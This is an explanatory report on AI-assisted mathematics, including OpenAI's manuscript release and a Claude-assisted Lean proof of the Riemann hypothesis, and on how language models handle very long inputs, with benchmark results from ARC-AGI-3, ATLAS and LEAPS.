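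OpenAI put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to be the price of each solution. Willison also pointed out that the company had not reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That number is needed to judge how good a model is at research. Ten correct solutions could come from a model that tried twelve problems, which could help a mathematician with most problems, or from one that tried ten thousand, which would rarely help.

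OpenAI supplied such a number with its next release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each consisting of a main result with its consequences and alternative proofs. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. A few results, including one about the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem had taken 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking,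 according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

The 372 families are about 9% of the problems, but the share that the model fully solved could be lower or higher. Some families contain only partial progress. However, OpenAI published only results that it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may also have solved problems that aren't in the release. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours of Pro thinking per published family, rather than three.

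The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can beat the best approximations already known. The release also settles the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

### How outsiders checked the manuscripts

More than half of the main results have no Lean code, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), so people have to read them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error, while OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

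The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the release. The share with errors is probably higher, because almost nobody could have read the others that quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are right or fixable but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Experts had mixed impressions of the manuscripts in their own fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard read thirty in number theory, found seven interesting, and noted that only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects other reactions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical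 Catholic University of Chile thought that those he saw cited other people's work better than before. A colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. These reactions are mostly about how well the papers are written and how interesting they are, not whether the proofs are correct. But a correct proof that no specialist can follow is of limited use to the field until someone rewrites it.

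Other researchers could use the formal results almost immediately. The Lean project behind *Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (2026) reuses 1,604 unchanged files that OpenAI had released in October and adds 300 new ones. At several points the written argument follows the formal proof instead of the more usual route.

A Lean check cannot establish that a theorem matches what its announcement claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced proofs about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and said they included the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released code shows only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem specifically excludes this kind unless the proof also establishes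 further properties. Woit's objection is to the press release and would stand even if all the code were correct.

### Linear programming

On 24 November, OpenAI released both the Hirsch disproof and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the kind of planning problem the bakery with limited flour and oven time has to solve. Huiberts called the two questions the big open problems in optimisation.

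Since 1979 mathematicians have known algorithms for linear programming whose number of steps stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem. That size includes the digits of the numbers, so if the bakery records its flour as 10.482139 kilograms instead of 10.5, the guarantee allows more steps even though the products and limits are the same. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the maximum number of steps depends only on how many products and limits there are. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale included the question of whether such an algorithm exists in a list of 18 problems for the next century.

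Because the Hirsch conjecture is false, the new algorithm can't just follow the edges of the original shape. The practical effect may be small at first, because everyday software stores numbers with a fixed number of digits and usually finishes long before it reaches the older limits.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The simplest estimate, n divided by its natural logarithm, gives 72,382. A better formula, the logarithmic integral, gives 78,628, which is off by only 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the logarithmic integral is always similarly accurate, and its error for a million can't be more than about 550.

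Bernhard Riemann connected the error to a function that starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The function is zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and a zero with real part β adds a wave of height roughly x to the power β. Because the zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, the waves are smallest if every β is exactly 1/2. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that this is so.

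There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴. If every zero has real part 1/2, estimates of that count have errors of around 10¹². A single zero with real part 7/8 would mean errors of around 10²¹.

### The steps before the proof

In a paper dated 11 August, Claude (2026) proved that at least two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. An earlier record, published in 2020, was five-twelfths. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, and two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, independently rederived the argument. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of asking Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Its published list of approaches includes more than a dozen that failed, with verdicts such as "no-go" and "no escape". Mathematicians learned little from the result about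 the error in counting primes, because a single zero off the line is enough to make that error large.

OpenAI's October release came closer, with a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and another, edited by people for readability, with the weaker boundary 11/12. Nobody had previously proved any fixed boundary below 1. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed techniques, reviewed the 11/12 manuscript and believed it was correct, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026). He thought it too early to say whether it would help with the full hypothesis.

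### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from that release on 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude. He had two ideas that fitted together in a simplified setting and steered the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

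The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in the late 1960s for a related problem, which was to count the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 among the remainders on division by a prime p. The related hypothesis implies that there are about p solutions, give or take a small multiple of √p. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

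Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and Alpöge describes the missing step as something like differentiating a whole number. He and Claude used theta lifts instead, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. In a long chain of these lifts, each lift serves as one repeat. To bound a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

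Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the central argument in 15 steps, which use elliptic curves (curves given by equations like the one above) and theta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises the main idea as a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰, so showing that it is smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ shows that it is zero. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible and also limited in size, and the conflict eventually yields the exponent 1/2.

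Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had called the October result a colossal shock, found this one "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Experts had recognised many ideas in the October proof as ones that people had toyed with.

### Checking it and reading it

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which passed every check described in the previous section. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy containing no executable code, in case something in the original files could interfere with them. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the code also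 proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

Reading the proof is a separate problem. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days, and also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to write what was apparently the first prose version. Two other prose versions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person has yet reviewed either in full.

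The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize problem. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not pay before the end of 2028. Its president says the rules date from before AI, and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge is eligible, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

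*Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper by other mathematicians from the same month, cites three of the Lean theorems by name. It also cites earlier papers that had to assume the hypothesis, whose results now hold without that assumption.

### What is left for people

People still mostly choose the problems. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) includes an unusually clear statement of who did what. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reviewed each other's work. The author chose the questions, selected the results, read the main text in full and checked the main formal definitions.

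This division may not last. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions in the October release, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that companies disclose the model, the prompts and the computing they used. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. The group had also advised companies not to try advanced problems on internal models, because the laboratories could then get ahead of everyone else in the field, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

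Many mathematicians want a proof to help them understand the result. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about why something is true, and that the Riemann proof doesn't explain this. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The objection is a serious one, but the 15-step outline and the shorter code appeared within days, partly with AI's help. If that continues, people will have a readable argument to study, though often one they did not find themselves.

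Reviewing has become the main bottleneck. The abstracts of OpenAI's manuscripts alone fill about 40 pages. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to the committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. If each paper needs three reviewers, the committee needs almost 5,000 reviews.

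The public names and the video make careless submissions more embarrassing and test whether an author understands the proof, but they don't make a long proof quicker to check.

### Open forecasts

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly answer every question whose answer it can quickly check. Traders now give it better than even odds of being resolved before 2028, up from about 5% a week before the Riemann proof. The market also put the chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 at 16%. Zvi thinks the 16% is too high and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. The Riemann proof moved opinion a lot, but it grew out of a known argument for a related problem, and it is unclear whether P versus NP has a similar starting point.

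Alpöge expects his method, given more time, to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. On 29 November Axiom announced a proof for two large classes of these functions. The code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly.

The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in March 2026, in Patel's *Terence Tao*, that combinations of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer, but he gave no date. Alpöge's work with Claude fits the prediction. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one agent, so they fit it only if choosing the question and tidying the manuscript count as the human contribution.

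## How models take in very long inputs

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. At 15 tokens a line, that is around 250 million tokens, while the context windows of most leading models hold about a million. Claude almost certainly never had more than a small part of the proof in its context window at once. Longer windows need more computing and memory, so agents often work on long tasks without them.

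### Comparing every token with those before it

In the sentence "Maria took her cat to the vet because it was limping", a model has to connect "it" with the cat. It does this with attention, a calculation that compares each token with the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To compare "it" with "cat", it multiplies the query of "it" by the key of "cat", number by number, and adds up the results to get a score s. It scores the other earlier tokens in the same way and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

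wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose "cat" scores 3, "Maria" and "vet" score 1 each, and the other words don't matter. "Cat" gets a weight of about 79%, and the other two get about 11% each. The model mixes the three values in those proportions and adds the result to the numbers that represent "it", so those numbers now mostly carry information about the cat.

The model compares tokens in pairs. A thousand tokens make about 500,000 pairs and ten thousand make about 50 million, so an input ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. A million tokens make about 500 billion pairs, and the model compares them many times across dozens of layers. Understanding AI estimates that a session with ten times as many tokens takes about 100 times the computing power. This estimate is too high for short inputs, because the rest of the model's arithmetic grows only in proportion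 to length, but it becomes more accurate as inputs get longer.

### The memory each token takes up

A token's key and value don't change when later tokens arrive, so the model stores them instead of working them out again. Consider a model with 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values that can pick up different connections). Each key is a list of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, and each value takes up the same space, so one token needs

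60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 2 = 245,760 bytes

That is about 246 kB for each token of four or five letters, or 246 GB for a million tokens. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has 80 GB of memory, so this store alone would fill more than three of them. The chips also have to read all of it for each new token the model writes.

Real models need similar amounts of memory. The programmer Willison reported in January 2025 that one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models needs at least 320 GB to process a million tokens. Its 14 billion weights take up only about 28 GB at two bytes each. In 2024, Google began letting customers keep a long document in this store. It halved the price of each question about the document but charged $4.50 an hour per million tokens for storage, or $180 to keep a million-token document for 40 hours.

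A model also has to process the whole input before it can write its first token. With a full million-token window, this can take more than two minutes, according to AI Central's *The million token models*.

### Ways to lengthen the window

Attention alone ignores word order, so models need a signal for each token's position. Most models rotate each token's query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. A model trained only on passages of 8,000 tokens has never processed the angles for token 30,000 and usually fails there. Developers can divide every position by four, so that token 32,000 gets the angle that token 8,000 used to have. This makes neighbouring tokens seem closer together, so the model needs some extra training to adjust. Alibaba instead used Dual Chunk Attention, which splits the input into chunks and reuses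 position numbers from the range the model already handles. Both methods let a model accept longer inputs, but neither reduces the computation those inputs require.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. If each token is compared only with the 4,096 tokens before it, a million tokens need about 4 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. Information can still travel further by passing from token to token through the layers, but details may get lost. Compressed attention shrinks the stored keys and values. Using one byte per number instead of two would cut the 246 GB to 123 GB, with some loss of precision. Other methods, such as FlashAttention, make ordinary attention faster without changing its results. FlashAttention moves less data around the chip, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length.

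A model with a running state keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with each token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the input, and a million tokens take only ten times as much work as 100,000. The drawback is that the model has to select what to keep before it receives the question. If the question is about the delivery address on page 212 of a 300-page contract, that detail may already be lost.

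Some developers combine attention with a running state, as Nvidia did in its Nemotron 3 models. If 10 of the 60 layers in the example used full attention and the rest used a running state, the store for a million tokens would shrink to about 41 GB. Understanding AI says nobody has found a viable alternative to attention, which may be true of models that drop it entirely.

Developers can also spread the input over many chips. If ten chips share a million-token input, each holds the keys and values of 100,000 tokens, about 25 GB, and the chips pass these around so that every token can still attend to all earlier ones. This loses no information, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. If the input length and the number of chips both grow tenfold, each chip has ten times as much attention to compute, and it also spends time passing data.

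### When longer training windows hurt

Developers also choose how long a window to train with. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only the window length. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The models' ability to predict ordinary text peaked with a window of about 8,192 tokens. Training with longer windows used more computing, so a smaller computing budget can't explain the declines.

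The researchers' explanation is that a model stores less in its weights when it can find the same information in its input. Suppose a travel book names the capital of Mongolia on page 1 and again on page 200. A model whose context window doesn't reach back to page 1 can predict the name on page 200 only if its weights hold the fact, but a model with a longer window can copy the name from page 1, so training does less to store it.

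Researchers trained models with up to 14 billion weights on exam questions that each came with eight documents. Models trained with more documents on the question's subject later did better when given helpful documents. But they did worse with no documents, and documents supporting a wrong answer misled them more easily.

The 2,048-token optimum probably doesn't apply to leading models, which are far larger and train on much more than books. It may also partly reflect the length of the test questions. But the pattern held at all four sizes, and the researchers found a similar one in two published families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-window versions consistently scored below the short-window versions, despite having more training data and longer documents. Developers may therefore have to give up some general knowledge to get a very long window.

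### Working past the window

An agent that works on a large codebase for a day can fill a million-token window several times. The simplest response is to drop the oldest messages. Compaction is better because it replaces them with a summary, but each new summary loses more detail. If each one keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, only 59% will be left after five summaries. The agent may retry a failed repair if the latest summary leaves out why it failed.

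An agent can also write notes to a file as it works. The notes survive every compaction, but they contain only what seemed important at the time. With retrieval, the scaffold keeps the full record outside the context window. This preserves details such as the exact wording of an old error message, but the agent has to search for the right thing to find them.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a combination of the two in its coding agent Codex. Astra keeps notes from one window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. The earlier windows remain searchable, so if the notes omit a test result, Astra can look it up. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option that would become Astra's default within weeks.

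For very large inputs, an agent can call copies of the model and give each one a part to read. Processing 10 million tokens in one window would take about 50 trillion comparisons per set of keys, while twenty copies reading 500,000 tokens each would need 2.5 trillion in total. If each copy wrote a 2,000-token report, the main model would have only 40,000 tokens to read. However, no copy would detect a contradiction between its part and another copy's.

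These methods can save money even when the window isn't full, because the model takes in everything in the window again at every step. At Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, a hundred steps with a full window would cost $1,000 if OpenAI didn't price stored tokens separately.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measured

The way a scaffold handles memory can change a benchmark score severalfold. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People had solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model takes and squares the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where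 a person needs 10 gets 1%.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, although it had already finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but if it had worked out that a blue tile opened a door, it might have to work that out again on the next move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

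When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score rose to 38.3% and its output tokens fell to about a sixth of the previous number. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize had used a plain scaffold to compare all models on equal terms. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepted general-purpose settings available to any customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results for two scaffolds. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while its Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

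| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its leaderboard page, *Results*, and a report on its December results by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The leaderboard page doesn't label the scaffold Fable 5.2 used to score 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter.

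GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% at maximum effort on the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in ARC Prize's own test, since the scaffolds were different. Still, on the Standard harness alone, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in about two months, so the models also improved a great deal.

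With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the best models. Weaker models still do badly. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 5.8% in October. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027.

### Why windows stopped growing so fast

In 2022 a typical context window held 4,096 tokens. Anthropic's Claude models reached 100,000 in 2023 and 200,000 by the end of that year. In February 2024 Google previewed Gemini 1.5 with a million-token window and reported research tests with 10 million. OpenAI released its first million-token models in April 2025, and Anthropic offered a million tokens to some customers that August. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* lists thirteen models with windows of a million or more as of June 2026. Meta has claimed 10 million for Llama 4 Scout since April 2025, but AI Central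 reports that independent tests suggest the model's recall worsens beyond a million.

The longest context windows grew less than tenfold in the two years from Gemini 1.5 to February 2026, as Latent Space's *Context Drought* points out. Epoch AI calculated that they grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023. At that rate, they would have gone from Gemini 1.5's length to 900 million tokens over the same two years.

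Cost is probably the main reason context windows aren't longer. In the example model, serving one user with a 900-million-token context would take about 220,000 GB of memory, or more than 2,700 H100 chips. Longer windows are also less useful than their size suggests, since Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew. Retrieval and compaction give agents a cheaper alternative.

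Companies seem to have used efficiency gains to lower the price of million-token inputs rather than to offer ten-million-token windows. Anthropic had charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens, but dropped the surcharge for its newest models in March 2026. According to Morph, filling a million-token window in June cost between $0.14 and $10, depending on the model.

### Open forecasts

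The writer swyx, in Latent Space, expects windows to stay near a million tokens for another five to ten years, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted a hundredfold increase. With full attention, a window of 100 million tokens would take 10,000 times as many comparisons as today's windows do and about 24,600 GB of memory in the example model, so Altman's forecast depends on forms of attention that need less computation and memory. But swyx's forecast looks too pessimistic, because in the mixed design with 10 attention layers out of 60, ten million tokens would need about 410 GB, less than twice what the plain design needs for one million.

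There may also be demand for a window of that size. Epoch AI suggests that a model could learn a job from someone's recent work interactions, if companies recorded them in a usable form. A person who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day processes about 5 million words, or 6.7 million tokens, in a working year.

Neither forecast specifies whether text that an agent can search counts as part of its context window. If an agent in 2030 has a million-token window and can search a record of 100 million tokens, both forecasters could claim to have been right.

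## How much of a long input models can use

The best models can now make good use of a million-token input on the simpler tests. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra almost always found the right passage among eight near-copies in inputs of up to a million tokens. GPT-5.4 had scored 37% on the same test earlier in the year. Models do much worse when the answer isn't written in the input and they have to work it out from the whole text.

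### Six kinds of test

Researchers first tested long context windows by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asking about it. Chroma, a company that makes search tools for AI applications, used a needle saying that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. It hid the needle in a collection of essays and asked the model what the classmate's best advice was.

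A harder version uses several near-identical needles. The input is a long conversation in which the user has asked for hundreds of pieces of writing, including, say, eight poems about penguins, and the model has to reproduce the third penguin poem.

In an adding-up test, the facts needed for the answer are spread through the text. For example, a model might get thousands of dated customer messages and have to count the complaints sent in March. The count is wrong if the model misses a few of them.

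To test whether models can follow links, researchers give them a long list of one-way links between randomly named points, such as "a3f leads to 9c2". The model has to list every point reachable from a given start in, say, three steps.

Tracking a changing state is like the street game with cups and balls. The model reads the balls' starting positions and then thousands of swaps, and has to say where the balls end up.

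The last kind of test gives the model a large part of a real code base. The model answers a multiple-choice question about how the program works, or writes a fix that has to pass the project's own tests.

### Scoring a range of lengths

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, combined most of these tests with others, such as recalling facts from a long conversation. They ran 26 models on 6,438 items at eight lengths, from 8,000 tokens to a million. For each skill they calculated a length-weighted average:

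score = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ to ℓₙ are the lengths in order, and sᵢ is the model's score at length ℓᵢ. Suppose a model scores 90 at 8,000 tokens, 80 at 128,000 and 40 at a million. Its average is 85 over the first 120,000-token stretch and 60 over the next 872,000-token stretch. The result is (120 × 85 + 872 × 60) / 992, or about 63, while the plain average of the three scores is 70. ATLAS uses eight lengths that double at each step, so the stretch from 512,000 tokens to a million gets about half of the weight.

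The overall score combines three groups: basic skills such as finding and counting, practical tasks such as coding, and two sets of questions about documents at their original lengths. Huang and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which penalises a weak group more than a plain average would. For example, group scores of 80, 80 and 40 give 60 instead of 67.

Testing one model this way takes about 1.7 billion tokens, nearly half of them at the longest length. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost about $17,000, which may help explain why companies often report a single test.

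### What models lose beyond 128,000 tokens

When Huang and colleagues raised the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score up to 128,000 tokens, but Opus 4.6 had the best up to a million. The questions about original documents count the same in both ranges, so the loss on the other tests was larger than these figures.

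Some of the loss reflects missing text rather than how well models read, because the test software cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's window. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's score for finding the right passage among near-copies fell from 88 to 47, but that its window held only 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of a million-token input. If it had kept scoring 88% on the text it received, and the passage was equally likely to be anywhere, it would have scored 44% at 512,000 tokens and 22% at a million, for a length-weighted average of about 55. Missing text could therefore account for about 33 of the 41 points it lost.

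Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, so missing text can't explain why its score on the same test fell from 85 to 50. It still scored 98 at learning how to label items from examples in the input, so a model can get worse at one skill at long lengths and keep another.

Basic skills only partly predict performance on practical tasks. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, basic scores accounted for 61% of the variation in practical scores. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on basic skills and 6th on practical tasks, while GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd and 12th. Finding passages and understanding code were almost unrelated, so a model's score for finding passages is a poor guide to how well it would work on a large code base. Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first of the 26 models at finding passages but 22nd at understanding code.

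### Which complaints from 2025 no longer hold

In July 2025, Chroma reported that models did worse on longer inputs, even when the question and the sentence containing the answer stayed the same and only the amount of other text changed. Adding a sentence that resembled the answer, such as a similar tip from a professor instead of a classmate, also made them do worse, and adding four did more harm than adding one. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models were more likely to respond that they could not find the answer.

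Scores on the eight-needle test are now much higher. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists the results Anthropic published in early 2026 for million-token inputs, and Willison reports GPT-6 Astra's score for inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens.

| Model | Eight-needle score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% |
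| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Astra's inputs were somewhat shorter on average, but that can't account for most of the gap. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, it scored 100%. At least the best model on this test can now pick the right passage from a very long input.

Models have improved less at following links. At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4%, up from 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hacker News' *System Card*. There seem to be no published scores on either test for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. If these models do as well as GPT-6 Astra, their scores on the eight-needle test would hardly differ.

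Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. That is more text than fits in the model's context window, so the claim covers its use of notes and summaries as well as its reading. In the card game Slay the Spire, being able to save notes in files helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

### Tracking changes and learning patterns

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on skills that needle tests don't measure. Half of its 12 tasks require the model to track a changing state. In the cup task, there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the model has to answer a question about one of them. A person with pen and paper could get it right by following only that table.

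The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which found facts in 512,000 tokens almost perfectly. But on the cups and two similar tasks, they often did no better than a simple guess, such as that each pile of coins was the same size as at the start. Some models' scores on LEAPS tasks fell by as much as 80% as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

In the other six tasks, the model has to learn a pattern from many examples, such as how two people play rock-paper-scissors. A longer input should help here. If someone plays rock half the time, an estimate from 25 games is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and an estimate from 2,500 games by about 1. Some models improved at first as the input grew, but most then got worse, so they were using the evidence less well as they got more of it.

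The models' recorded reasoning shows two ways they went wrong. A Qwen model copied out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at swap 817, although only about one swap in a hundred involved the table in the question. In a market-forecasting task, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the data, and ignored the rest of the data.

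These results probably understate what an agent could do. The models were told not to solve the tracking tasks with code, but an agent could write a short program that follows the cups without error. Yen and colleagues argue that many real tasks are too loosely structured for such a program, such as working out which offers are still open in a long negotiation. The models tested were also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the newest ones may do better.

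### Harder tasks at the same length

Length is only one of the things that make a long input difficult. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tests whether a model can find the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order among about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens. Another version of the test adds eight near-misses, such as "ant, cow, bee, dog, elk", where one pair is in the wrong order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning effort set to high.

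| Near-misses | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Eight, scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight, close to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The inputs were equally long in all three cases. Jain and Velingker suspect that near-misses grouped around the answer form a distinctive region that the model can find and then check carefully.

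The effect was much weaker in lists of words from real documents. The scattered near-misses lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. The collapse to almost zero may therefore be rare in ordinary reading, although both models scored lower on the real documents even without the near-misses.

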